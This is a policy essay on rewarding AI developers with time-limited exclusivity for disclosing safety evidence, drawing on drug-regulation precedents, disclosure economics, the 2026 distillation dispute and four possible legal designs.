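In a 2020 article, Jonathan Darrow and Aaron Kesselheim called antibiotic innovation since the Act "disappointing," mainly because so few of the qualifying drugs attack bacteria in a new way. Kong and Zhao reply that new combinations and new uses of old drugs matter too. The Act seems to have produced more research, but it gives a modest variation the same five extra years of exclusivity as a new type of antibiotic. Unlike a written request, it doesn't specify a question the company has to answer.

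### An old gout drug

Colchicine shows how badly exclusivity can work when cheap versions of a drug already exist. People have used it against gout for centuries, and several companies sold it in the United States without FDA approval. One of them, URL Pharma, ran new trials and won approval in 2009, along with three years of exclusivity for treating gout flares and seven for a rare inherited disease. The FDA later ordered unapproved versions off the market. Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon studied the change in price, and the systematic review reports that it rose more than 50-fold.

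In return, the public got URL Pharma's gout trial, which showed that a low dose of colchicine worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. That is useful to know about a drug that is poisonous in excess. But the trial was small and short, and a public agency could have paid for it directly at a tiny fraction of what patients and insurers then spent. A company that develops a new drug at least adds a treatment, whereas the reward for colchicine took away a cheap product that people were already using.

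### Paying in speed

A priority review voucher rewards a company without keeping any generic off the market. Its holder can use it to shorten the FDA's target for reviewing a future drug from ten months to about six, or can sell it to another company. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, though most have sold for much less.

Companies can earn vouchers for drugs that treat rare childhood diseases. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026), the drug must have a new active ingredient and promise a significant improvement in treatment, and the application must rely on studies in children and not seek approval for adults. The FDA had awarded 32 of these vouchers by the time of *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, its status report to Congress for 2015 to 2020.

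The rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived it on February 3, 2026, and extended it through September 2029 (Spencer Fane, *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029*, 2026). The FDA awarded nine vouchers in 2024, six in 2025 and seven in 2026 by April 9. Serebrov infers that the lapse had little short-term impact (*Pediatric PRVs top the voucher popularity contest*, 2026). That doesn't show that companies would develop the same drugs without vouchers, because the drugs approved in 2025 had already been in development for years.

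A voucher's price depends on what a buyer would pay to get some other drug to market sooner, so a company with a tiny market can earn as much as one with a large market. This avoids the antibiotic maker's problem under pediatric exclusivity. But the voucher has a serious flaw as a way of buying information, because a company earns it only if the FDA approves the drug and gets nothing for a careful trial that shows a treatment does not work.

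### Gilead's extra years

Patent term extension has paid some of the largest sums for the least new information. Morten's main example is Genvoya, a Gilead HIV drug whose extension may have been worth $10 billion. Genvoya contains a newer form of the drug tenofovir that is easier on the kidneys and bones than the form Gilead sold first. Patient advocates allege that Gilead held back the safer form for years to protect its profits from the older one. Gilead denies this and says it stopped work on the newer form in 2004 because the compound did not seem different enough from the one already on sale.

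In December 2019, the patient group PrEP4All asked the patent office to refuse the extension. It claimed that Gilead had left important information out of its application, which was a narrower argument than the public allegation. The office rejected the petition in February 2020.

Gilead also earned pediatric exclusivity for Genvoya's ingredients in September 2021, according to FDA's *List of Determinations Including Written Request*. To earn it, Gilead had to complete FDA-specified studies in children, a condition that the much longer patent extension did not carry.

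### Whether longer protection brings more drugs

These cases do not show what companies would have done with less protection. Comparing drugs with long and short protection doesn't show this either, because companies try harder to protect the drugs they expect to succeed. *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019) avoids this problem.

Gaessler and Wagner followed 920 drug candidates whose European patents a rival had challenged while the drug was still in development. If the company lost its patent, it would still have data exclusivity after approval, but this would often expire before the patent would have. They could therefore work out how much protection each project had lost and see whether the drug reached the market.

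Companies might still defend the patents on their best drugs more vigorously, so Gaessler and Wagner used only the differences in protection that came from who sat on the panel hearing the challenge. The examiner who originally granted a patent sometimes sits on that panel, and panels that include this examiner are less likely to strike the patent down. Whether the examiner takes part has nothing to do with how promising the drug is, so the comparison works much as if the economists had assigned shorter protection at random.

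They found that losing one year of expected exclusivity lowered the likelihood of approval by about 3.5%. The overall approval rate was 30.5%. Companies usually dropped a project soon after losing the patent. The effect came largely from patents lost early in development, when most of the money had yet to be spent, and from large companies, which had other projects to turn to. In a summary for general readers, they conclude that weakening protection would probably be counterproductive.

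The result is good evidence that companies respond to exclusivity, but it is less useful for deciding how much to offer. Gaessler and Wagner studied drugs valuable enough for a rival to challenge. They also counted approvals, which are a poor measure of how much patients benefited or what higher prices cost them.

### Too little for some drugs, too much for others

The case for longer protection is strongest for drugs with long trials. These trials use up much of a patent's term, which gives companies a reason to avoid treatments that take a long time to prove, such as those meant to prevent a disease or stop it early. Gaessler and Wagner cite theoretical work by Eric Budish and colleagues that recommends data exclusivity as a remedy, because it starts at approval however long the trials took. Patent term extension also helps, but it is limited to five years, which is too short to make up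 for the longest trials.

Critics who think companies already get too much also have evidence. Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, found that companies substantially delay generic competition by holding several patents on one drug, but that the extra time increases new drug development only minimally. In Australia, an official panel concluded that patent term extensions had not increased pharmaceutical research. *Patent term extension and test data protection obligations* reports that a second review, in 2016, put their cost at 260 million Australian dollars a year and called them "unwarranted" and "expensive." But Australia is a small market, so a longer patent there would do little to change a global company's plans.

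Durvasula and Ouellette's *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* found that the number of patents per drug has risen sharply over four decades, but the average time a drug spends without generic competition has changed little. Generic companies have been challenging the additional patents about as fast as brand-name companies can obtain them. It is therefore less clear than critics sometimes suggest that brand-name companies have been gaining ever more exclusivity.

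Timing may explain much of the disagreement. A company that expects more protection before it starts expensive trials may go ahead with a drug it would otherwise drop, which fits Gaessler and Wagner's finding that early losses matter most. Protection added late in a successful drug's life mostly rewards a decision the company made long ago. Similarly, a reward for disclosure would change an AI developer's behavior only if the developer knew about it while still deciding what to test or reveal.

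### A price closer to the cost

Of these designs, pediatric exclusivity came closest to buying information at a reasonable price, at least for drugs with modest sales. The FDA specified the studies it wanted and granted exclusivity only for completed work, whatever the results. For best-selling drugs, the studies were equally useful, but the public paid many times what they cost.

Shortening the reward would not solve this. With three months instead of six, the reflux company would still have gained $250 million, while the antibiotic maker would have lost even more. Li and colleagues expect a shorter reward to discourage studies of low-selling drugs, including some that are very important for children. An extension of any length is worth nothing for a drug with no protection left, so the National Institutes of Health pays for some studies of off-patent drugs itself. Those studies had led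 to 34 label changes by 2024.

Sinha and colleagues suggest a fixed award for each requested study, which the company could claim as soon as it finished the study instead of waiting years for its money. The public would save most on the drugs that sell best. The award would be politically difficult because Congress would have to budget for it, whereas the cost of six more months of high prices never appears in a budget. The FDA would also have to set each award high enough to attract companies without relying on their own estimates of what a study costs.

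A uniform period of exclusivity for AI would have the same fault as the six months. The developer with the most revenue would receive the largest reward, even if a smaller rival had shown evaluators more. The reward might not cover a smaller developer's cost of taking part, although its models could be just as dangerous.

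## When a developer gains by disclosing

Some developers may disclose without any outside reward. If customers assume that a silent company has something to hide, a company with good results gains by publishing them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this suspicion can lead nearly every company to disclose. If that happened in AI, nobody would need to pay for disclosure or require it by law.

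### How silence comes to look bad

Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety, and the models scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers can't see the scores, but each developer can prove its own. If all five stay silent, customers treat every model as a 50, so the developer with the 90 does better by publishing. The other four then average 40, so the developers with the 70 and the 50 gain by publishing too. The last two average 20, so the developer with the 30 publishes, and customers can work out that the one still silent has the worst model. Economists call this unraveling.

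Whether a developer gains by disclosing depends on buyers asking what a seller has left out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A skeptical buyer would wonder why the salesman chose that chart.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions behind the result. Few of them hold for frontier AI.

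| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Buyers can rank products on a single scale of quality | No. A model can be safe in biology and dangerous in hacking |
| Sellers know the quality of their own products | Only partly. Tests can give wildly uncertain answers |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No |
| Sellers do not react strategically to one another | No. A few developers watch each other closely |
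| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful. Much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A bank and a student have different worries |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on the market | No. Outsiders don't know how dangerous the worst models are |

### When disclosure is expensive

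Even a modest cost can stop the unraveling early. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, describe the outcome with one equation:

**P = E(x | x < P + c)**

A company discloses only if the true value of its product, x, minus the cost of disclosing, c, is at least P, the price buyers will pay when a company stays silent. Buyers set P at the average value of the products whose makers stay silent.

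Suppose product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs every company 10. Companies with products worth less than 20 then stay silent, and P is 10, the average value of their products. If the cost rises to 30, companies with products worth less than 60 stay silent, and P rises to 30 because the silent group now includes some decent products. Higher costs therefore make silence less suspicious, which gives companies another reason to choose it.

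Bertomeu and colleagues add that the cost of disclosing usually differs between companies and that outsiders can't see it. A silent developer might have a dangerous model, or a safe one built with a training method it badly wants to protect. The researchers tested the idea on company earnings forecasts. Many forecasts contained bad news, which companies would never volunteer if they all faced the same cost.

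Full disclosure can occur even when disclosing has a cost. If silence could conceal an extreme loss, buyers may offer silent companies so little that everyone else pays to disclose. The potential for catastrophic outcomes from AI may not create this pressure, because a customer has little reason to pay less for a model that might help somebody attack strangers.

A developer can want information about its training data for itself and still refuse to share it. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, examined tools that trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it most. They thought developers already had good reasons to build these tools, which could help reduce false statements and filter out bad data. But they expected most developers to keep the tools private, because public access would mostly help other people, including copyright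 holders looking for their own work. As a compromise, they suggested that developers allow queries about selected examples only.

### Buyers who don't punish silence

AI developers do not seem to lose many customers by being secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than on incentives across the industry. If buyers reliably avoided secretive developers, the incentive to disclose would be obvious.

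Business customers may demand more disclosure than consumers do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four developers that sell only to businesses were considerably more open than the nine that sell partly or entirely to consumers. On questions about how companies build their models, the business-only developers earned about five times as many points on average. Four companies are too few to prove that customers caused the difference, but corporate buyers have lawyers and purchasing departments that can question developers.

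Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that insurers, auditors, investors and large purchasers could reward disclosure. In their account, an AI investment is worth its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty. A cautious buyer would therefore pay more after a disclosure that narrows the range of possible losses, even if the expected return stays the same. Cyber insurers already charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with bad security.

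However, Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have kept up sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses. These customers have less need to know how risky the model is, so indemnities can reduce the pressure on providers to disclose, though providers still have a reason to reduce the risk.

Consumers are probably the weakest source of pressure. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* presents a model in which even a small fraction of customers who always assume a product is safe reduces a company's incentive to disclose. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants seldom posted their hygiene reports until the law made them. They also explain that a cigarette maker whose product was less harmful than others would still have hesitated to publish the long-term risks, because the news could have put people off smoking altogether.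 An AI developer whose result is alarming but slightly better than its rivals' may keep quiet for the same reason.

### Companies that would rather not know

A company that has never tested its product has nothing to disclose, and buyers may be unable to tell it from a company that tested and found something bad. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how the second company can hide behind the first. In simplified notation, their condition is:

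**S = qA + (1 − q)H**

S is the risk buyers expect from a silent company, q is the share of silent companies that never tested, A is the average risk of all products, and H is the average risk found by companies that tested and kept quiet.

Suppose risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most dangerous, and half of all developers have tested their models. Developers that find a score above about 59 then stay silent. About 71% of the silent developers never tested, so buyers expect a silent developer's model to score about 59. A developer whose model scored 95 can therefore stay silent and have buyers assume a 59. If 90% of developers had tested, buyers would assume a 76. Just confirming publicly that a developer has tested its model would therefore make its silence about the result more damaging.

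Requiring companies to disclose their test results can lead them to test less. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests can publish good news and suppress bad news. Buyers also suspect companies that stay silent, which gives companies another reason to test. A disclosure requirement weakens both motives. A company that tests must publish whatever it finds, and buyers assume that a company that publishes nothing has no results, rather than bad ones it is hiding. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

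A disclosure rule can discourage companies from testing. The government could prevent this by also controlling how much they test, but regulators seldom know enough to do this well. For example, when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. AI developers have to test what their models can do to sell them, so a disclosure rule probably wouldn't discourage those tests much, but it might discourage developers from looking for hidden dangers that no customer has asked about.

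### Warnings that rivals can read

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof its AI is dangerous. Publishing the proof lets defenders prepare, for example by patching vulnerable software. But advanced models are more likely to have dangerous abilities, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most when this happens, so the most advanced laboratories stay silent most often.

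Rewarding public warnings has a side effect in this model. A larger reward brings in more warnings from advanced laboratories, which makes a warning a better sign of progress. The rival then speeds up more often, until the extra competition deters some of those laboratories again. Ding illustrates the effect with made-up values:

| | Moderate reward | Large reward | Moderate reward plus a confidential channel |
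|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The large reward leads laboratories to report more dangers but makes the world less safe. The confidential channel works much better because a laboratory worried about losing its lead can alert defenders without alerting its rival.

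In the model, a warning reveals only the danger, but real warnings often include performance figures from which rivals can learn more. There is some evidence that developers react to this kind of news. OpenAI has said it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough. But Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule.

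If Ding is right, a disclosure bargain should reward developers at least as much for confidential access as for public warnings. Developers can already give such access to evaluators working under nondisclosure agreements, and the information could be published once it is too old to help a rival.

### When a developer would accept

If customers won't reward disclosure enough, somebody else has to make up the difference. A developer that cares only about money would accept a bargain when:

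**R > C + (p × L) + (b × D)**

R is the value of the reward, including any goodwill the developer gains from taking part, and C is the cost of complying. The chance of a leak is p, and the developer would lose L if one happened. The chance that evaluators find something bad is b, and the developer would lose D if they did.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a new model earns $500 million a month at release and $50 million a month late in its life. Complying with the disclosure terms costs the developer $10 million. A leak would cost $3 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, which adds an expected $30 million. There is also a 10% chance that evaluators find a problem that delays release by two months. That delay would cost $1 billion in sales, so it adds an expected $100 million. The total expected cost of disclosing is $140 million.

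One possible reward is six months of exclusivity late in the model's life. This is worth $300 million if the model would otherwise earn nothing in those months and exclusivity preserves all its late earnings. Another is permission to release the model two weeks earlier, which brings in about $250 million at the early rate. The developer should accept either one, but a developer that expected to lose more from disclosure than the reward is worth would not.

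| Chance of a bad finding | Expected cost | Net gain with six late months | Net gain with two weeks' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 million | $210 million | $160 million |
| 10% | $140 million | $160 million | $110 million |
| 25% | $290 million | $10 million | −$40 million |
| 50% | $540 million | −$240 million | −$290 million |

The exclusivity makes disclosure worthwhile for a developer only if the chance of a bad finding is below 26%, and the early release does so only if the chance is below 21%. The developer with a 50% chance therefore refuses both, although evaluators most need to see its model.

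If exclusivity preserved only a third of the late earnings, it would be worth $100 million, and even the developer with a 10% chance of a bad finding would refuse to disclose. If the leak risk were 5% instead of 1%, disclosure would cost that developer $260 million, more than the early release is worth. Better security for evaluators' access could therefore persuade some developers to disclose without a larger reward.

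### Who stays out

A voluntary bargain attracts the developers least likely to receive a bad finding. Suppose the chance of a bad finding is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a large group of developers, and a government offers all of them the reward worth $300 million. Only developers whose chance is below 26% accept. Evaluators then find problems in about 13% of the models they examine, but would have found them in about 63% of the models they never see. Anyone judging the industry by the published results would think it far safer than it is.

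Hospitals behave in much the same way. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing.

A larger reward would bring in more developers, but it would be expensive. In the example, a developer certain to get a bad result would need more than $1.04 billion to participate. If every developer received the same reward, one whose participation costs $140 million would also get more than $1.04 billion. Makers of best-selling drugs were overpaid for pediatric studies in a similar way.

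### Bringing in developers with more to hide

A bargain can reward a developer for taking the test whatever the result, as pediatric exclusivity does. If the developer in the example received the six months only after a clean result, the exclusivity would stop being worthwhile at a 20% chance of a bad finding instead of 26%. The unconditional reward helps only somewhat, because the developer still loses $1 billion if its release is delayed. Cutting the delay to one month would help more. It would lower the expected cost for the developer with a 50% chance of a bad finding to $290 million, just low enough for it to accept the bargain. But a dangerous model might then reach the public a month sooner.

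The timing of the developer's decision also matters. Suppose the developer with the 10% risk can run the test in private before signing up. There is a 90% chance that the test finds nothing bad, in which case taking part costs only $40 million. If the test does find a problem, taking part would cost $1.04 billion, so the developer declines and the evaluators never hear about it. If the developer has to sign before the test, it compares a $300 million benefit with an expected cost of $140 million, accepts, and must share the result with the evaluators whatever it is.

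An early commitment works only if the developer can't easily withdraw. If this developer found a bad result, it would save $740 million by giving up the reward and withdrawing, so the penalty for withdrawing would have to exceed that. The developer would also need to face penalties for false disclosure, or it could take the reward and conceal the finding. A commitment covering every model a developer trained over several years would make it harder to leave out the worrying ones.

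The agreement should also name the evaluator in advance. Dranove and Jin describe research on credit ratings in which companies shop around and publish only the ratings they like. The published ratings then look too favorable even if every agency is unbiased. A developer that could hire three evaluators and publish only one report would have the same advantage.

Less detailed grades might persuade developers with mediocre results to be evaluated. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2014) shows that a certifier can sometimes inform the public better by announcing only "pass" than by publishing an exact score. A company that scored 73 out of 100 may not want to advertise the number, but it will apply for a certificate that makes it look the same as a company that scored 90. The extra participation can outweigh the lost detail. This doesn't help with developers that expect to fail, and a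 regulator would still want to see the full findings in confidence.

Finally, a government can penalize developers that refuse. In the example, a penalty of more than $240 million would persuade the developer with the 50% risk to accept the exclusivity. With no reward, the penalty would have to exceed $540 million, and the bargain would amount to a legal requirement that developers could pay to avoid.

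Customers might impose some of this penalty themselves. Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on US AI strategy, proposes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Ball expects few large corporations to use models from an uncertified developer, which would probably also have trouble getting insurance. Businesses seem more likely than consumers to avoid uncertified developers, but no such system exists yet to test this.

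### How long a frontier model stays valuable

The example assumes that a new model earns ten times as much per month as an old one. Ball argues similarly in the same 2026 Hyperdimensional essay that developers recover "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball gives no figures, and was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in faster releases.

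The pace of new models fits the claim. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in early April 2026, and METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol by June. A model that its developer is ready to replace after a few months can't stay at the frontier for long. However, customers may keep paying for an older model because it is cheaper or because they have built software around it.

Progress in algorithms alone would reduce a model's value more slowly than Ball suggests. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a rival would still need about 77% of the original amount three months after a model's release, and about 35% after a year. Most of the early loss in value must therefore come from rivals that spend heavily on better models, rather than from cheap imitations.

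Monthly revenue and usage data for each model would settle whether Ball's claim is right, but developers disclose little about usage, as Wan and colleagues found, so outsiders can't check it. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish a figure as precise as ten to one.

Which reward a developer would prefer depends partly on how much a model earns in a late month compared with a month at the start. Six late months of full exclusivity are worth the same as a two-week head start if a late month earns one-twelfth as much. If exclusivity preserves only half of the late earnings, a late month would have to earn more than one-sixth as much for exclusivity to be the better offer. When models lose value quickly, a bad finding also costs the developer more, because the delay uses up the model's most profitable months. A developer with doubts about its own model will therefore need a larger reward.

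## Offering AI developers time-limited exclusivity

A drug company values exclusivity because rivals could otherwise use its trials to get copies of its drug approved. An AI developer would value exclusivity only if it covered something rivals would otherwise use, such as the model's weights, answers, safety evidence or training method. Existing law protects these unevenly, so developers keep most of them secret.

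### What the law protects now

Copyright covers the code that runs a model but probably not the weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes for this reason that copyright is unlikely to protect weights in most cases. Copyright in weights is also doubtful in Europe, according to the legal guide Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), and the EU's top court has not recognized it.

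Patents suit training methods better than finished models. The European Patent Office treats an AI model as a mathematical method and doesn't grant patents on mathematical methods alone. A model can still be part of a patentable invention if it helps solve a technical problem, such as processing medical images. The applicant usually doesn't have to reveal the training dataset. In the United States, patents in this area seldom survive the courts' tests for abstract ideas and adequate descriptions, according to Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*.

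The EU also has a database right, which gives 15 years of protection to a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on a legal blog, argues that weights might qualify. The main obstacle is that the right covers spending on gathering existing material but not on creating new material, and training seems to create the weights. The post suggests that training reorganizes information already present in the data. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also argues that the right can cover weights. Only EU-based makers can hold it, so France's Mistral might benefit but an American developer would not.

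Developers therefore depend mainly on trade secrecy, which has serious gaps. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, points out that a rival may lawfully discover the same information independently or through reverse engineering. A developer may also struggle to show that a rival took its secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a California judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

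Contracts fill some of the gaps. Developers commonly forbid customers from training competing systems on a model's outputs. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that judges should hesitate to enforce such terms, which give developers a kind of control that copyright law deliberately withholds. Contracts also generally bind only the people who agreed to them.

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses trade secret protection for them, whereas an author keeps the copyright in a published book. Giving evaluators confidential access doesn't end trade secret protection, so the lack of a right that survives disclosure mainly discourages wider disclosure and increases the developer's loss from a leak. Such a right would reward the developer for disclosing and reduce its loss if the information leaked.

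### The dispute over distillation

The 2026 dispute over Chinese distillation shows that many US officials and lawmakers already want stronger protection for developers. To distill a model, a company sends it questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. The company doesn't need a copy of the weights and may not need many answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used the examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, but it can transfer selected skills cheaply.

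In July, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms of use.

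China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard practice at talks in Chengdu in July, and that they said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

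An offer of time-limited exclusivity means little while the law on distillation is unsettled. Distillation is not itself illegal, and a company that distills OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in violation of their terms may have breached a contract without stealing anything the law recognizes as property. A new legal right would make this unlawful in the United States, but China could still treat it as normal.

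The value of such a right is also unclear. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If they are right, Chinese companies would keep catching up without distillation, though perhaps more slowly.

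### Protection with nothing asked in return

Congress is already considering some protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would direct the State Department to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would also create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions against them, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22.

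Under the bill's definitions and its planned assessment of foreign companies, a developer can receive protection without having shown its safety evidence to anyone. If Congress grants protection on these terms, it will have less to offer developers later in exchange for access.

The bill could even discourage disclosure. As introduced, it covers only "closed-source" models, whose owners do not willingly share key information, such as the weights, with third parties. Read literally, this could exclude a developer that gave its weights to an outside evaluator. A developer that let evaluators work on its servers would probably still be covered, but a law meant to encourage access should make that explicit.

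A second, bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on resisting distillation. One of its sponsors made the standard case for exclusivity in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), arguing that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation gives companies an incentive to steal instead of innovating.

### Four designs for exclusivity

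A brief search found no published proposal to give AI developers exclusivity in return for showing evaluators their models' internals. The closest is Guan's plan, which includes a short compulsory-licensing window and a levy for companies that directly clone protected weights. Guan would also grant legal immunities conditional on transparency and safety, but these seem meant mostly for people who distill or study a model, so much of the transparency would come from them rather than the original developer.

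The four designs below are therefore constructions for analysis, and the lengths are only illustrations.

| Design | Trigger | Length | What the developer shows, and to whom | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right against distillation | An evaluator confirms that it received the agreed access | 12 months from the model's release | A version without safeguards, raw reasoning and internal test reports, to the evaluator in confidence | Companies that train competing models on the protected model's answers |
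| Bar on relying on safety evidence | A regulator accepts the evidence | 2 years from acceptance | Full test reports, to the regulator and then the public | Companies that want to use the reports to get their own models approved |
| Right in deposited weights | The developer deposits the weights, or a secure record of them, with an evaluator | 3 years from deposit | Weights and activations, to the evaluator in confidence | Anyone who runs or sells the weights, or an altered version, without permission |
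| Short patent with fuller disclosure | The patent office approves the description | 4 years from the grant | The training method and safety tests of the resulting model, to the public | Anyone who uses the method, including people who invented it independently |

### A right against distillation

Developers probably want this design most, and it is fair to independent inventors because a rival that reached the same performance with its own data and methods would owe nothing.

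Developers' contracts already forbid competitors from distilling their models, so the reward would be only the extra protection a statute adds. The statute could apply to a rival that bought a collection of answers from a middleman and never agreed to the developer's terms. It could also stop American businesses from using a model that a foreign company had trained unlawfully.

The right would be hard to enforce because distillation is hard to prove. The House bill would let the government infer a customer's purpose from the volume, timing and pattern of its queries. This might expose a campaign of millions of requests, but a customer that collected only 5,000 answers could look like an ordinary business user. AI-written text is also common online, so a company might train on a protected model's answers without having requested them. Excusing every company that claimed this would make the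 right nearly useless, but if the law excused none, any developer that trains on web pages could be sued.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) suggests a narrower test, requiring both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Maldonado objects to relying on terms of service because they differ between companies, change often and forbid many harmless things. The narrower test would be fairer to users, but it would cover less copying and so be worth less to developers.

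### A bar on relying on safety evidence

This design copies data exclusivity most closely, but it is probably the weakest reward of the four. A drug's original trials also apply to a generic copy, whereas a rival developer's model has different weights, so the first developer's test results are little evidence of whether the rival's model is safe. The rival therefore gains almost nothing by relying on those results, and banning it from doing so is worth almost nothing to the first developer.

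The design would matter more if the government required approval for AI models and some applicants were selling adapted versions of an approved model. The regulator could let them rely on the original model's tests after a waiting period. But fine-tuning can restore dangerous abilities that a developer has removed, so the regulator should probably still ask for new tests.

### A right in deposited weights

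An exclusive right in model weights would still protect a developer after a leak, unlike a trade secret. It would not restrict rivals that trained their own models, because their weights would be different.

The developer could register a hash of the weights and let the evaluator inspect them on the developer's servers, rather than hand over a full copy. However, a hash identifies only an exact copy, so a thief could defeat it by changing a single weight. To enforce its exclusive right, the developer would have to let a court's expert compare the suspect weights with the originals.

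The right would need a firm end date. Under the EU's database right, a substantial new investment can start another 15-year term, and Wolters Kluwer suggests that retraining or fine-tuning a model might count. A developer that updated its model regularly could then keep its protection indefinitely. Limiting the right to three years from the first deposit, with no renewal for later fine-tuning, would prevent this.

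This right helps developers mainly if they suffer a theft, and a foreign thief could ignore it. It might appeal more to a developer that wants to publish its weights but charge large companies for using them. Wolters Kluwer similarly argues that a database right would let developers enforce open-source license conditions even against parties with no direct contract with them. Publishing the weights would give the public far more access than the other designs would, including people who want to misuse the model.

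Copyright holders could complicate exclusivity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* explores the idea that weights are a copy or derivative of the works used in training. A Munich court moved toward this view in November 2025, when it held that song lyrics memorized in an OpenAI model's parameters were reproductions. A developer that claimed a right in its weights might therefore have to share control of them with authors, and those authors would know from the deposit where to look for evidence.

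### Shorter patents with fuller disclosure

A patent is the only one of the four that would stop a rival from using a method the rival discovered independently. This would be a serious drawback in frontier AI, where a few companies work on similar problems and may find the same method within months of each other. Each might end up with patents that could block the others. They could solve this by licensing their patents to one another, but a new company with none to trade could be shut out.

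Patents on training methods would also be hard to enforce. Rivals train their models on private servers, so the patent owner may never learn that they used the method. Foreign developers could read the patent's description and start using the method at once. This design has an advantage when products change quickly, because some methods stay useful longer than any single model. However, a patent often takes years to grant.

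Fuller patent disclosure would not necessarily help evaluators. Rivals could learn how to build a capable model from a detailed training recipe, but evaluators mostly want to know whether the finished model is dangerous. The law would have to require safety tests separately. Even then, a developer could keep its most valuable methods secret and patent only the less important ones, so the tests would cover the wrong models.

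### Rivals abroad and rivals at home

AI models are much harder to keep out of a market than foreign copies of a drug, which a regulator can keep out of pharmacies because the seller needs permission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Tracing those products is much harder than locating physical equipment.

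Exclusivity would still have some effect in the American market. The committees examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Large companies like these would probably stop using a model if a court found that its maker had distilled it unlawfully. They would then have to pay more for a replacement, so American businesses would pay for much of the reward, as patients do with drug exclusivity.

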